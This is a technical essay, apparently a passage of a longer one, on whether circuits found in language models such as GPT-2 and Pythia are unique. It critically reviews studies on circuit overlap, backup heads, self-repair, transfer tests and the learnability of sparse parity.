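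Chen and colleagues ran the 11 common edges alone, with everything else set to zero, and the model still got more than 90 per cent of the prompts right. So nearly all of the edges in a typical circuit of 900 are unnecessary for most prompts, and low overlap among those edges is weak evidence for separate circuits.

Circuits A and B share only 96 edges, so removing A from the model leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place. The model's accuracy without A is 46.2 per cent, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, so B does not serve as an independent route to the answer. Either B cannot work without some of the shared edges, or the other edges that remain interfere with it. The completeness part of the loss makes this outcome likely, because it pushes each search to include whatever the rest of the model would need to do the task.

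### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues then searched the 11 common edges for the smallest subset that retained most of the performance. They found a circuit of three edges that runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. On its own, this circuit gets 86.7 per cent of IOI prompts right.

We can infer roughly how such a small circuit succeeds from its wiring. None of its edges leads to the head's query or key, so the head has no information about where to attend and must give every position the same weight. In the prompt about Mary and John, the main difference between the names is then that John occurs twice. If the head lowers the score of every name it reads, John's score would go down twice, so the circuit could prefer Mary. If this explanation is right, the circuit counts names and does not follow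 the chain of steps that Tigges and colleagues found in Pythia.

Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the full model, in every combination:

| Edges removed from the full model | IOI accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Input to first MLP block | 99.9% |
| First MLP block to head | 99.9% |
| Head to output | 99.8% |
| First MLP block to head, and head to output | 31.6% |
| Input to first MLP block, and head to output | 31.4% |
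| Input to first MLP block, and first MLP block to head | 31.3% |
| All three | 31.2% |

As Chen and colleagues conclude, no single edge is indispensable. But the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that the edges matter because they form a chain. Cutting a chain once should do as much damage as cutting it twice, but one cut does almost nothing and two cuts bring accuracy well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The edges must also affect the answer by routes outside the chain, through the thousands of other edges still active.

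The three edges do look indispensable as a group. Removing them from the circuits found with the penalty reduced average accuracy to 52.3 per cent. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three from the start, DiscoGP found no IOI circuit with more than 80 per cent accuracy.

They got around this by splitting IOI into two halves according to the order of the names. In ABBA prompts, such as the one about Mary and John, the answer is the first name mentioned. In BABA prompts, such as "Then, Brian and Justin had a long argument. Afterwards Brian said to", it is the second. The search then found accurate circuits for each half that used none of the three edges and less than 3.5 per cent of all edges. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that even the group of three is unnecessary. However, splitting the task also makes it easier. A circuit can solve every BABA prompt by always choosing the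 second name, without checking which name occurs twice, but it would then fail on every ABBA prompt. The experiment shows that circuits can do each half without the three edges, but not that a single circuit can do the whole task without them.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) also reports that the circuit found depends on the choice of examples. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found on an equal mixture of two tasks was faithful to both, while a circuit found on either task alone was not faithful to both.

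### How the test affects the number of circuits

In these experiments, accuracy measures only which of two names is more likely. Suppose the full model gives Mary a probability of 60 per cent and John 5 per cent. A circuit that gives them 0.002 and 0.001 per cent, and gives nearly all the remaining probability to an unrelated word, would also count as correct. Because this test is lenient, more circuits pass it, and they may have little in common.

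In Chen and colleagues' tests of another search method, Edge Pruning, the circuits from different runs overlapped much more when the method had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token than when it optimised only for the task. On IOI, the lowest overlap between any two runs rose from 0.064 to 0.340. The number of edges common to all runs rose from 35 to 226, while the average circuit grew only from about 320 edges to 499. On the documentation task, overlap rose from 0.109 to 0.344.

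Chen and colleagues interpret the higher overlap as only apparent stability, caused by edges that preserve the overall output but have little to do with the task. That may be part of the explanation. But a circuit is supposed to account for what the model does, and a circuit that matches all the model's probabilities explains more of that than a circuit that only ranks two names correctly. The stricter test reduces the variety of circuits but doesn't eliminate it, since some pairs still shared only about a third of their edges.

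The ablation method has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues ran a third search method, ACDC, several times on IOI, changing only the order in which it examined the heads within each layer. When removed edges transmitted values from another prompt, the circuits averaged about 353 edges, and 174 of the 608 edges found in any circuit (29 per cent) were in all of them. When removed edges transmitted zero, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, and only 4 per cent of the edges found in any circuit were in all of them. One possible reason is that components rely on inputs that hardly vary from prompt to prompt. Zero ablation removes these inputs, so the circuit needs extra edges to restore them. If many combinations of edges can do that, the circuits will differ even when the edges that carry information about the names are the same.

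ACDC's sensitivity to the order of the heads is also a fault in the search method. ACDC removes edges one at a time, and early decisions limit later ones, so two runs can return different circuits that contain the same core.

### The mathematical argument

Chen and colleagues support their experiments with a proof that two circuits with little overlap can both be faithful. The proof assumes that each edge adds a fixed amount to the model's output scores for a given prompt, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' effects. If two different sets of edges have nearly the same sum on every prompt, and the model prefers the right answer by a large enough margin to outweigh the small difference, both circuits give the same answers.

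The theorem assumes that two such sets exist, which is most of what it is supposed to prove. Chen and colleagues try to justify this assumption with a counting argument that divides the possible outputs into a finite number of boxes. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two must fall in the same box and therefore have nearly the same effect.

This argument works only if the number of prompts is small. The theorem counts one edge for each head and each MLP block, which makes 12 × 13 = 156 for GPT-2 small, so there are at most 2 to the power of 156 circuits. The number of boxes is at least 2 to the power of *D*, where *D* is the number of prompts multiplied by the number of output scores per prompt. With 156 prompts or more, there are at least as many boxes as circuits, and the argument no longer guarantees that two circuits share a box. Sharing a box also shows only that two circuits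 agree with each other. Showing that they agree with the full model requires the further assumption that removing the other edges barely changes the scores. The theorem explains how redundancy could produce several faithful circuits, but experiments are needed to show whether GPT-2 contains them.

### Circuits that work together and backups

A circuit that can do a task on its own may not be active when the whole model runs. Several circuits may contribute to the answer at the same time, or one may produce most of it while another becomes active only if the first is damaged. Chen and colleagues believe that their circuits already work together in the undamaged model. Their main test cannot confirm this, because it sets more than 95 per cent of the edges to zero and so puts the remaining components in conditions that never occur in normal use.

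A more direct test is to measure what each component contributes while the rest of the model is running. Because the final state of the residual stream is a sum, an analyst can calculate a component's direct effect, which is how much it adds to the correct token's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability). If several routes have a substantial direct effect at once, they are working in parallel. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that this happens in Llama-2 7B, where several pathways write the answer simultaneously during step-by-step reasoning.

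Backup circuits have little direct effect until other components are ablated. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the IOI task in 2022, found heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output, and backup heads that take over when those main heads are ablated.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed the same behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their prompts asked for facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct effect with the loss of score when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the loss was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the replacement can also disrupt later layers.

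This happened because later layers compensated. In one example, when McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 contributed more to the right answer. They named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The compensation was usually partial. Some of it came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the most likely token but lowered it less after the ablation. An analyst who measures only the final answer can mistake this weaker suppression for a backup circuit.

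McGrath and colleagues' model had such backups even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so rewards redundancy.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found that compensation can occur even when no other component changes what it does. They ablated single heads in several model families on ordinary text, and defined self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect that the model recovers. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads showed some self-repair, including heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, which have no attention or MLP layers after them.

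The explanation lies in LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a number *S* that grows with the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so *S* falls to a new value *S′* and everything that remains is scaled up:

change in logit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S′*) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which one head contributes 0.5. If removing the head makes *S*/*S′* equal to 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The model has recovered 0.19 of the 0.5, or 38 per cent, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect could account for about 30 per cent of self-repair.

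The rest varied greatly from token to token. Some tokens had hardly any self-repair, while for others the logit rose when the head was removed. So if a model can still do a task after an ablation, that isn't enough to show it has a backup circuit. The analyst also has to find specific components whose direct effects grow after the ablation, and check that this happens consistently across prompts.

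### Every subset of twelve neurons

An analyst can still test every combination in a language model after narrowing the search to a few components. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected groups of 12 MLP neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of each. The main experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar, his father's killer. Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' values at the last token of the question with their values from a simpler question, whose answer is Simba. The answer counts as flipped if Simba's first token then has a higher logit than Scar's.

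Yavuz tried this on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, testing each model only on questions it could answer. Replacing all 12 neurons flipped the answer to most of the questions, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. The full group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had between four and eight neurons, depending on the model. Yavuz then looked for pairs of subsets that shared no neurons and could each flip the answer alone.

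| Model | Questions tested | Answer flipped by all 12 neurons | Of these, with two separate subsets that flip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer's logit started less than 4 above the alternative's, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger gap. Yavuz calls this result exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the data from Qwen3-1.7B. Yavuz also identified the separate subsets from the logits alone, without checking that the model would write the other answer.

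This pattern can occur without two circuits. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so a group that pushes the model well past the point where its answer flips can often be split into two parts that are each strong enough to flip it. When the model is less confident, a smaller push is enough, so there are more ways to split the group. The subsets also show only which neurons can push the model to a wrong answer, which is a weaker finding than a circuit that produces the right one.

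A preliminary experiment on capital cities supports the suspicion that zero ablation exaggerates the importance of some components. Setting 12 selected neurons in Qwen3-0.6B to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. But when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals, the preference hardly changed. Their activations were almost the same for every question, so the model depended on them, but not for information about a particular city.

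## Testing whether two different-looking circuits are different mechanisms

Two circuits with little overlap may carry out different algorithms, or they may be two selections of edges from one redundant mechanism. An analyst can narrow this down by first running tests that need only the circuits' outputs, then tests that examine their internal values.

### Do the circuits compute the same function?

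The easiest test is to give both circuits the same inputs and compare their answers. Circuits that always agree may still use different steps, as the Clock and Pizza algorithms do. Systematic disagreement is evidence of different algorithms, but a few isolated disagreements are weaker evidence, because two imprecise implementations of the same algorithm can make different mistakes.

Unlike modular addition, most tasks have too many inputs to check them all, so the analyst has to test a random sample. If two circuits agree on 3,000 random inputs, we can be 95 per cent confident that they disagree on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of all inputs. For a task with 30-bit inputs, they could still disagree on up to about a million.

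A carefully chosen set of examples might do better than a random one. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) study how small such a set can be. They call a set of labelled examples a certificate for a function if every model in a given class that gets those examples right also computes the function on all other inputs. They prove that adding only one attention head to the last layer and six numbers to each position of the residual stream can make the required certificate exponentially larger.

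The proof constructs a large family of models that are almost right:

1. Choose *t* of the *n* input bits. These bits can form 2 to the power of *t* patterns, and each pattern defines a block of inputs.
2. For each block, build a "deceiver", a model that computes the original function everywhere else but gives one fixed answer inside the block. Choose the fixed answer that is wrong for at least half of the block.
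3. The extra head makes this possible. Four of the new numbers mark whether each position matches the pattern, contradicts it or is irrelevant, and the head uses them to detect the pattern. The other two numbers carry the result to the output, where it overrides the original answer.
4. The blocks do not overlap, so one labelled example can expose at most one deceiver. A certificate therefore needs at least one example from every block.

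With *t* = 20, this means more than a million examples. The result holds for every function that the smaller architecture can compute, including some that had small certificates before the enlargement. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis show that functions with small certificates exist by repeatedly choosing an input on which the remaining candidate functions disagree and keeping the smaller group. Each example at least halves the candidates, so a polynomial number of examples leaves only one. They prove a similar result, which needs only one extra gate, for circuits made of threshold gates, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a cut-off.

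The certificate no longer has to be exponentially large if the analyst tolerates errors on a fixed share of inputs, but even 1 per cent of all inputs is an exponentially large number. If the analyst allows only a polynomial number of errors, the certificate must still be exponentially large.

The theorem concerns idealised transformers whose heads attend only to the best-matching positions, and it requires the examples to rule out every other function in the class. An analyst comparing two particular circuits can look at the weights and needs only one input on which the circuits differ, but that input can be hard to find. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also trained 150 ordinary small transformers for each number length to recognise whether one binary number is the sum of two others. The models had to pass checks on up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. On a larger test set, 10 of the 150 models for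 10-bit numbers still made errors, with a median of five, and no two failed on the same input.

Ten examples chosen with hindsight would reveal errors in all ten models. A random sample would need 3,010,601 examples, about 96 per cent of the test set, for a 95 per cent chance of doing the same. Nobody planted these errors, so functions that match except on a few scattered inputs are a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

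### Running each circuit on the other's inputs

If an analyst finds two circuits using different kinds of input, the next step is to test each circuit on the inputs used to find the other. A circuit specialised for one kind of input should do worse on the other kind.

Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model has to predict the target. They sorted the words into four bands by frequency in the training data and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition drew words from all four bands. They ran ACDC, the method that removes edges one at a time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Three runs per condition on each model, each with fresh words, gave 75 circuits.

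The edges alone suggested that the circuits were specialised. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band overlapped by 38.5 per cent on average, against 36.6 per cent for circuits from different bands. The difference was small but statistically reliable in all five models. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words also tended to have more edges than those for common words.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the edges that appeared in only one condition and added them to the edges shared by all five. If these band-specific edges did specialised work, they should help mainly on their own band. The measure is

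transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

In the largest model, the band-specific edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97 per cent. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 point. Transfer efficiency was lowest in the smallest model, at 81 per cent. Only 1 to 2 per cent of band-specific edges appeared in all three runs, which suggests that the search selected most of them by chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialization" for circuits that look specialised but provide no clear advantage on their own inputs.

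They also looked for a core common to the circuits. The edges selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The smallest model's figure was unreliable because that model could do the task only 30 to 67 per cent of the time. The edges selected in all five conditions recovered 71 per cent in the smallest model and only 14 per cent in the largest. The 99 per cent result shows that one common subgraph is enough for all the bands, though any one circuit may lack some of its edges.

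Bayat Makou and colleagues used the strict core to show that lenient scoring inflated accuracy by up to 85 points. In the largest model, the core's accuracy was 12 per cent with only its own edges active, and about 97 per cent with all other edges leaving its components active too. In the smallest model, the gap was 22 points. Lenient scoring can make an incomplete circuit look complete and hide differences between circuits that use the same components but different edges.

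Whole circuits transferred less evenly than the band-specific edges. In the largest model, circuits for the two rarer bands were 92.1 per cent accurate on common words, while circuits for the two more common bands were only 71.7 per cent accurate on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. The smaller circuits evidently lack edges needed for rare words, even if those edges would also help on common words.

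A weak form of specialisation also remains possible. Band-specific edges had a small but statistically significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own band. The advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but the three largest models barely worked under that treatment, so there was little left to measure. When removed edges transmitted average values instead, the advantage in those models was larger, at 5 to 7 points, but not statistically significant.

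A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, with another 75 circuits, gave similar results. Transfer efficiency was 94 to 99 per cent across the bands matched for word length, and the majority core again recovered nearly all the performance. But the imbalance between rare and common words reversed in four of the five models.

### Can the transfer test detect a real difference?

Bayat Makou and colleagues built a positive control, a task in which they knew the conditions depended on different components. A cue at the start of the prompt tells the model which of two rules to follow. Under one rule, it finds the earlier occurrence of a token and copies the token that came next. Under the other, it ignores the rest of the prompt and looks up the answer in a table memorised during training.

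Seven of ten small transformers learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads in the later layers damaged only copying, and ablating the MLP blocks damaged only lookup. The usual procedure found clear differences between the circuits for the two rules in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 per cent, and circuits for different rules by 21 per cent. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −6 per cent, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

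The control shows that the procedure can detect circuits that compute different functions, since the two rules require different answers to otherwise identical prompts. The procedure could still miss a difference between two algorithms for the same function, because each could work perfectly on the other's inputs. For example, K-composition and Q-composition can both copy common and rare words. High transfer is therefore evidence against specialisation, but it cannot establish that the circuits share an algorithm.

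A shared core can also mislead if it consists of parts that the model needs for every task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied circuits of attention heads and whole MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. With one search method, EAP-IG, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit. EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 56 per cent on average, while the circuits that EAP-IG and another method found for the same task overlapped by only 23 per cent.

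An analyst should check that a shared core matters more for the task in question than for unrelated tasks. The core that Bayat Makou and colleagues found looks less generic, because in their largest model the strict core included all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head. This is better evidence for a common mechanism than transfer alone, because it connects the core to known steps of the copying algorithm.

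### Swapping internal values

Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran interchange interventions. They took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt, inserted it into a prompt from another frequency band, and checked whether the model now gave the first prompt's answer. It did so at least 94 per cent of the time for every pair of bands in the four larger models. Success rates for swaps within a band and between bands differed by no more than 0.4 percentage points.

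The result depends on where they made the swap. They report the layer where it worked best, which was the last layer in two of the four larger models and had only two layers after it in the others. By then the stream probably contains the answer in nearly final form, so the swap would succeed however the model had worked it out. They also made the swap in the full model, not in the extracted circuits. The experiment is good evidence that all the bands represent the answer in the same way, but it provides little evidence about the earlier steps.

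Earlier processing did differ in one respect. Bayat Makou and colleagues converted the stream into a prediction after each layer and found that the prediction settled later for rare words. It settled after 78 to 90 per cent of the layers for rare words and after 61 to 72 per cent for common words. They found no clear cause for the delay. The extracted circuits had the same delay as the full models, so the search did not create it.

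A more informative swap replaces a value halfway through the computation, where the candidate algorithms would store different information. For induction, this is the output of the early head, which differs between K-composition and Q-composition. To compare two circuits in one model, the analyst can run each with everything else ablated and transfer a value from one run to the other. If the receiving circuit continues the computation correctly after transfers at several such points, the two circuits probably share those steps. If it works only with values from its own runs, the circuits represent the intermediate results differently, and the analyst has to find out whether the algorithms differ or only the encodings.

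### Comparing interpretations without writing them down

Swapping intermediate values requires a hypothesis about what each value means. Sun and Toneva (2026) try to avoid this requirement in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They use "interpretation" to mean the algorithm at a chosen level of detail, and treat two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other.

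Nobody can list all those models, so their method, Congruity, works with a sample:

1. Change components of the first model that lie outside its circuit. The resulting variant should still use the same algorithm.
2. Compare the first model's internal representations with those of the variant and of the second model, judging similarity by how well a linear transformation converts one set into the other. Record 1 if the variant is at least as similar, and 0 otherwise.
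3. Do the same starting from the second model and a variant of it.
4. Repeat *n* times and add up the results to get *s*.

congruity = 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|

If each model is always closer to its own variant, *s*/*n* is 2 and congruity is 0. If the representations do not reveal which model a variant came from, the variant's own model is closer about half the time, so *s*/*n* is about 1 and congruity is close to 1.

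Sun and Toneva first tested the method on models whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six transformers by hand, four that sort the list and two that find duplicates by counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Congruity was high for models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how closely two algorithms were related.

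They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on IOI, the task with Mary and John. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier manual analyses, which found that circuits are similar within each family but differ between them.

The IOI result is less conclusive than the experiment with hand-written models. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in architecture and training data, so their representations might differ even if they solved IOI in the same way. A useful control would be a task that both families are known to solve with the same algorithm. The analyst also doesn't have to interpret the circuit to use the method, but does have to find it first to know which components lie outside it.

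### Looking for a core subspace

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) compares models by their "cores" rather than by their edges or whole representations. A core is a small set of directions in a layer's activations that carries the information needed for a task. Schiffman looks for it with a method called Algorithmic Core Extraction (ACE). Two models could use different heads and weights and still have equivalent cores.

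For *N* inputs, let *H* be the table of activations in one layer, with one row for each input and the average subtracted. Let *J* record how strongly each task output responds to a small change in each activation. ACE multiplies the two tables and applies singular value decomposition, a standard way of ranking the most important directions in a table:

*H J*ᵀ = *U* Σ *V*ᵀ

A direction ranks highly if the activations vary along it and the outputs depend on it. The leading columns of *U*, mapped back into activation space, define the core. The core is sufficient if the model still does the task with only the core left in that layer, and necessary if removing it reduces performance to about chance. The analyst can then fit a simple linear rule to the core's values to see what they represent.

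Schiffman began with three small transformers that learned to predict a four-state Markov chain, a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each model had a three-dimensional core in its 64-dimensional activations. The cores pointed in almost perpendicular directions, but after a linear change of coordinates their values had a correlation of about 0.99. The fitted rules also recovered the chain's eigenvalues, which determine how quickly the influence of the starting state fades.

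This agreement shows that all three models represent the current state in a small subspace, but models with different algorithms for using that state could pass the same test. A core that represents only the current state consists of four points. A linear transformation can turn any four centred points that span three dimensions into any other such set, and fitting how one point follows another recovers the same eigenvalues from any such arrangement.

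A similar problem arises with modular addition. Schiffman found cores that rotate by fixed angles when the sum increases by 1, but both the Clock and the Pizza produce answers of that form. With continued weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the cores also grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions during training as the models added rotations at more frequencies. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed stable, while the number that had to be removed to disable it rose. Two models could therefore have cores of very different sizes because one trained longer.

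ACE also worked on six pretrained language models, from GPT-2 small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. For subject–verb agreement, each model had a one-dimensional core in a late layer, and reversing the activations along that dimension usually made the model prefer the wrong verb form. Positions along this dimension correlated between models at 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 across families. The models represent grammatical number similarly near the output, but they may identify the subject by different steps.

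The results for IOI come closer to comparing algorithms, because they cover two points in the computation. A core at the final position of the prompt was sufficient for the behaviour in all six models, but removing it reduced performance only slightly. Schiffman then added a second core at the repeated name, in an earlier layer. Keeping only the two cores at their sites preserved the behaviour, reversing either one made the models choose the wrong name, and removing both reduced performance towards chance.

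He also fitted a linear rule that predicts the final core from the earlier one. When fitted to the same model, the rule explained 77 per cent of the change in the final core after a swap at the earlier site. A rule fitted to another model explained 60 per cent on average, but none when he shuffled the alignment between the models. This is good evidence that the models pass similar information between the two sites. It is compatible with the low congruity between GPT-2 and Pythia, since Schiffman tested no Pythia models and examined only two steps of the computation.

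### Circuits that do not seem to be interchangeable

In *Explanation Multiplicity* (August 2026), Mahale argues that circuits can differ in function as well as in their edges. Mahale examines whether two competent analysts would submit the same explanation of a model under the European Union's AI Act. He searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of search objective, ablation method, source of replacement values, performance measure, size threshold, prompt wording and random seed.

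The searches produced 7,561 usable results, with a median overlap of 4 per cent between circuits. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short description, such as "early layers, distributed". Two randomly chosen results had different descriptions 73 per cent of the time. When Mahale left size out of the descriptions and compared only circuits of equal size, the figure was still 27 per cent.

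Mahale then compared which prompts the circuits got right, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The circuits agreed on 60 per cent of prompts, but kappa was only 0.015, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable, and presents this as an answer to the argument about phantom specialisation.

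The two studies differ in more than their conclusions:

| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Task | Copying; subject–verb agreement | IOI |
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of words | Seven analysis settings |
| Size of circuits | 400 to 3,600 edges for copying | 10 to 10,000 edges |
| Accuracy of circuits | At least 80% of the full model's on copying, above 70M parameters | 51% to 95%, depending on size |
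| Test of function | Transfer between inputs, shared cores, swapped values | Agreement on which prompts are right |

Differences in circuit size explain part of the low overlap. About a third of Mahale's results are circuits with 10 edges, and more than a quarter are circuits with 10,000. A 10-edge circuit can overlap with a 10,000-edge one by at most 0.1 per cent, and such pairs make up about 18 per cent of all comparisons. The smallest circuits were also only about 51 per cent accurate, close to random guessing between the two names, and circuits at that level will agree with others only by chance, whatever mechanism they came from.

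Kappa stayed below 0.05 even among the largest circuits, which were about 95 per cent accurate. At that accuracy, kappa mainly measures whether the circuits' rare errors coincide. If two circuits each get 95 of 100 prompts right and fail on different ones, they agree on 90 prompts. Chance would produce agreement on 90.5, so kappa is slightly below zero. The two circuits could still use the same algorithm and differ only in which difficult prompts they get wrong.

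This measure may not distinguish the two studies. In the four larger Pythia models, the copying circuits agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples. Circuits with the same average accuracies would agree on roughly 79 to 92 per cent if they made errors independently. The evidence that the copying circuits are interchangeable therefore comes from the transfer tests and the shared core, which have no equivalent in Mahale's study.

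Mahale's results are strong evidence that the choice of settings can change both the circuit an analyst reports and how well that circuit works, but they do not establish that the accurate circuits use different mechanisms. The most useful next step would be to run the transfer and intermediate-swap tests on accurate circuits of equal size from Mahale's collection. Mahale plans to replicate the results on Pythia-160m, which would remove the difference in model but not the differences in task and test.

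### From test results to conclusions

The table assumes that the analyst scores each circuit with only its own edges active. By the table's standard, the high accuracy of Chen and colleagues' low-overlap IOI circuits shows that they give the same answers, but not whether they use the same steps.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| One of the circuits is close to guessing on its own inputs | No conclusion about mechanisms; find a more accurate circuit first |
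| The circuits disagree systematically on some kind of input | They use different algorithms, unless one circuit is merely incomplete |
| The circuits agree on a random sample | They rarely disagree on inputs of that kind; their algorithms may differ |
| The circuits agree on every possible input | They compute the same function; their algorithms may differ |
| One circuit fails on the other's inputs | It is specialised or incomplete; if the missing edges help equally on both sets of inputs, it is probably incomplete |
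| Each circuit works on the other's inputs | There is no sign of specialisation; their algorithms may differ |
| The circuits share a core that is enough for the task | They probably share a mechanism, if the core matters much less for unrelated tasks |
| Swapped values work only near the output | The circuits represent the answer in the same way; earlier steps may differ |
| Swapped values work at the points where the candidate algorithms differ | The circuits share a mechanism, at the level of detail tested |
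| Intermediate swaps have the effects predicted by a different algorithm for each circuit | The circuits are different mechanisms for the same function |
| Congruity is high, or the core subspaces match | The models represent similar information; test intermediate values before concluding that they share an algorithm |
| Congruity is low | The interpretations probably differ, if the models score high on a task they are known to solve alike |

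## Estimating how long training needs to find a circuit

Training can take a very long time to find a small circuit. Gradient descent works in small steps, so it makes quick progress only if a partly built circuit already does better than none. For some tasks, a circuit that is missing just one input does no better than guessing.

### Two circuits that differ in one sign

Suppose the input is *n* random bits and the answer depends on *k* = 3 of them, which training has to identify. A circuit has three hidden units, *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, where *h*ⱼ is 1 if at least *j* of the three chosen bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Two different sets of readout weights then give two different functions:

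count = *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃

parity = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + *h*₃

| Chosen bits that are 1 | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | *h*₃ | Count | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Both circuits have nine connections from the bits to the hidden units and three from the hidden units to the output. Their weight norms are also equal, because the circuits differ only in the sign of one readout weight.

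Now suppose that training has found only some of the chosen bits. If all inputs are equally likely, the lowest mean squared error that a network can reach with those bits is:

| Chosen bits found | Error on the count | Error on parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Each bit the network finds reduces its error on the count. The count averages 2 when a chosen bit is 1 and 1 when it is 0, so the bit's correlation with the count is 0.58. But parity averages 0.5 in both cases, because the other two bits are equally likely to contain an odd or an even number of 1s. Even a network that has found two of the three bits can't predict parity better than chance.

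With *n* = 50, a search for the count circuit can check the 50 bits one at a time. Single bits and pairs give no information about the parity, so a search for the parity circuit has to check whole sets. There are 19,600 sets of three bits and about 10 billion sets of ten, while the circuit grows only from three hidden units to ten.

A wrong set predicts the correct parity for half of all inputs, so each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets. After 50 examples, the chance that any wrong set of ten bits still fits them all is less than 1 in 100,000. Fifty examples are therefore almost always enough to identify the correct set, but finding it may take a great deal of computation.

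### Learning from averages

A cleverer search might avoid going through the sets one by one. Theorists study what such a search could achieve using the statistical query model, in which the learner can only request averages. The learner chooses a function *q*(*x*, *y*) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of *q* over the data, with an error of up to τ, the tolerance. It can base each query on earlier answers and do any amount of computation between queries.

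Gradient descent fits this model because a gradient is an average over examples. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, show this for squared error. If *f*(*x*) is the network's output and ∇*f*(*x*) is the list of its responses to a small change in each weight, then

gradient = average of 2*f*(*x*)∇*f*(*x*) − average of 2*y*∇*f*(*x*)

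The first average does not involve the labels, so the learner can calculate it from the distribution of the inputs. The second is equivalent to one statistical query per weight. In practice, training estimates these averages from a batch of examples, with an error of roughly 1 divided by the square root of the batch size. A tolerance of 0.01 therefore corresponds to a batch of about 10,000 examples.

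*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) outlines why sparse parity is hard for such a learner. The argument is easier to follow with the bits written as +1 and −1, because the parity of a set of bits is then their product.

1. Any two different parities have zero correlation. For example, multiplying *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ by *x*₁*x*₂*x*₄ leaves *x*₃*x*₄, which is +1 and −1 equally often.
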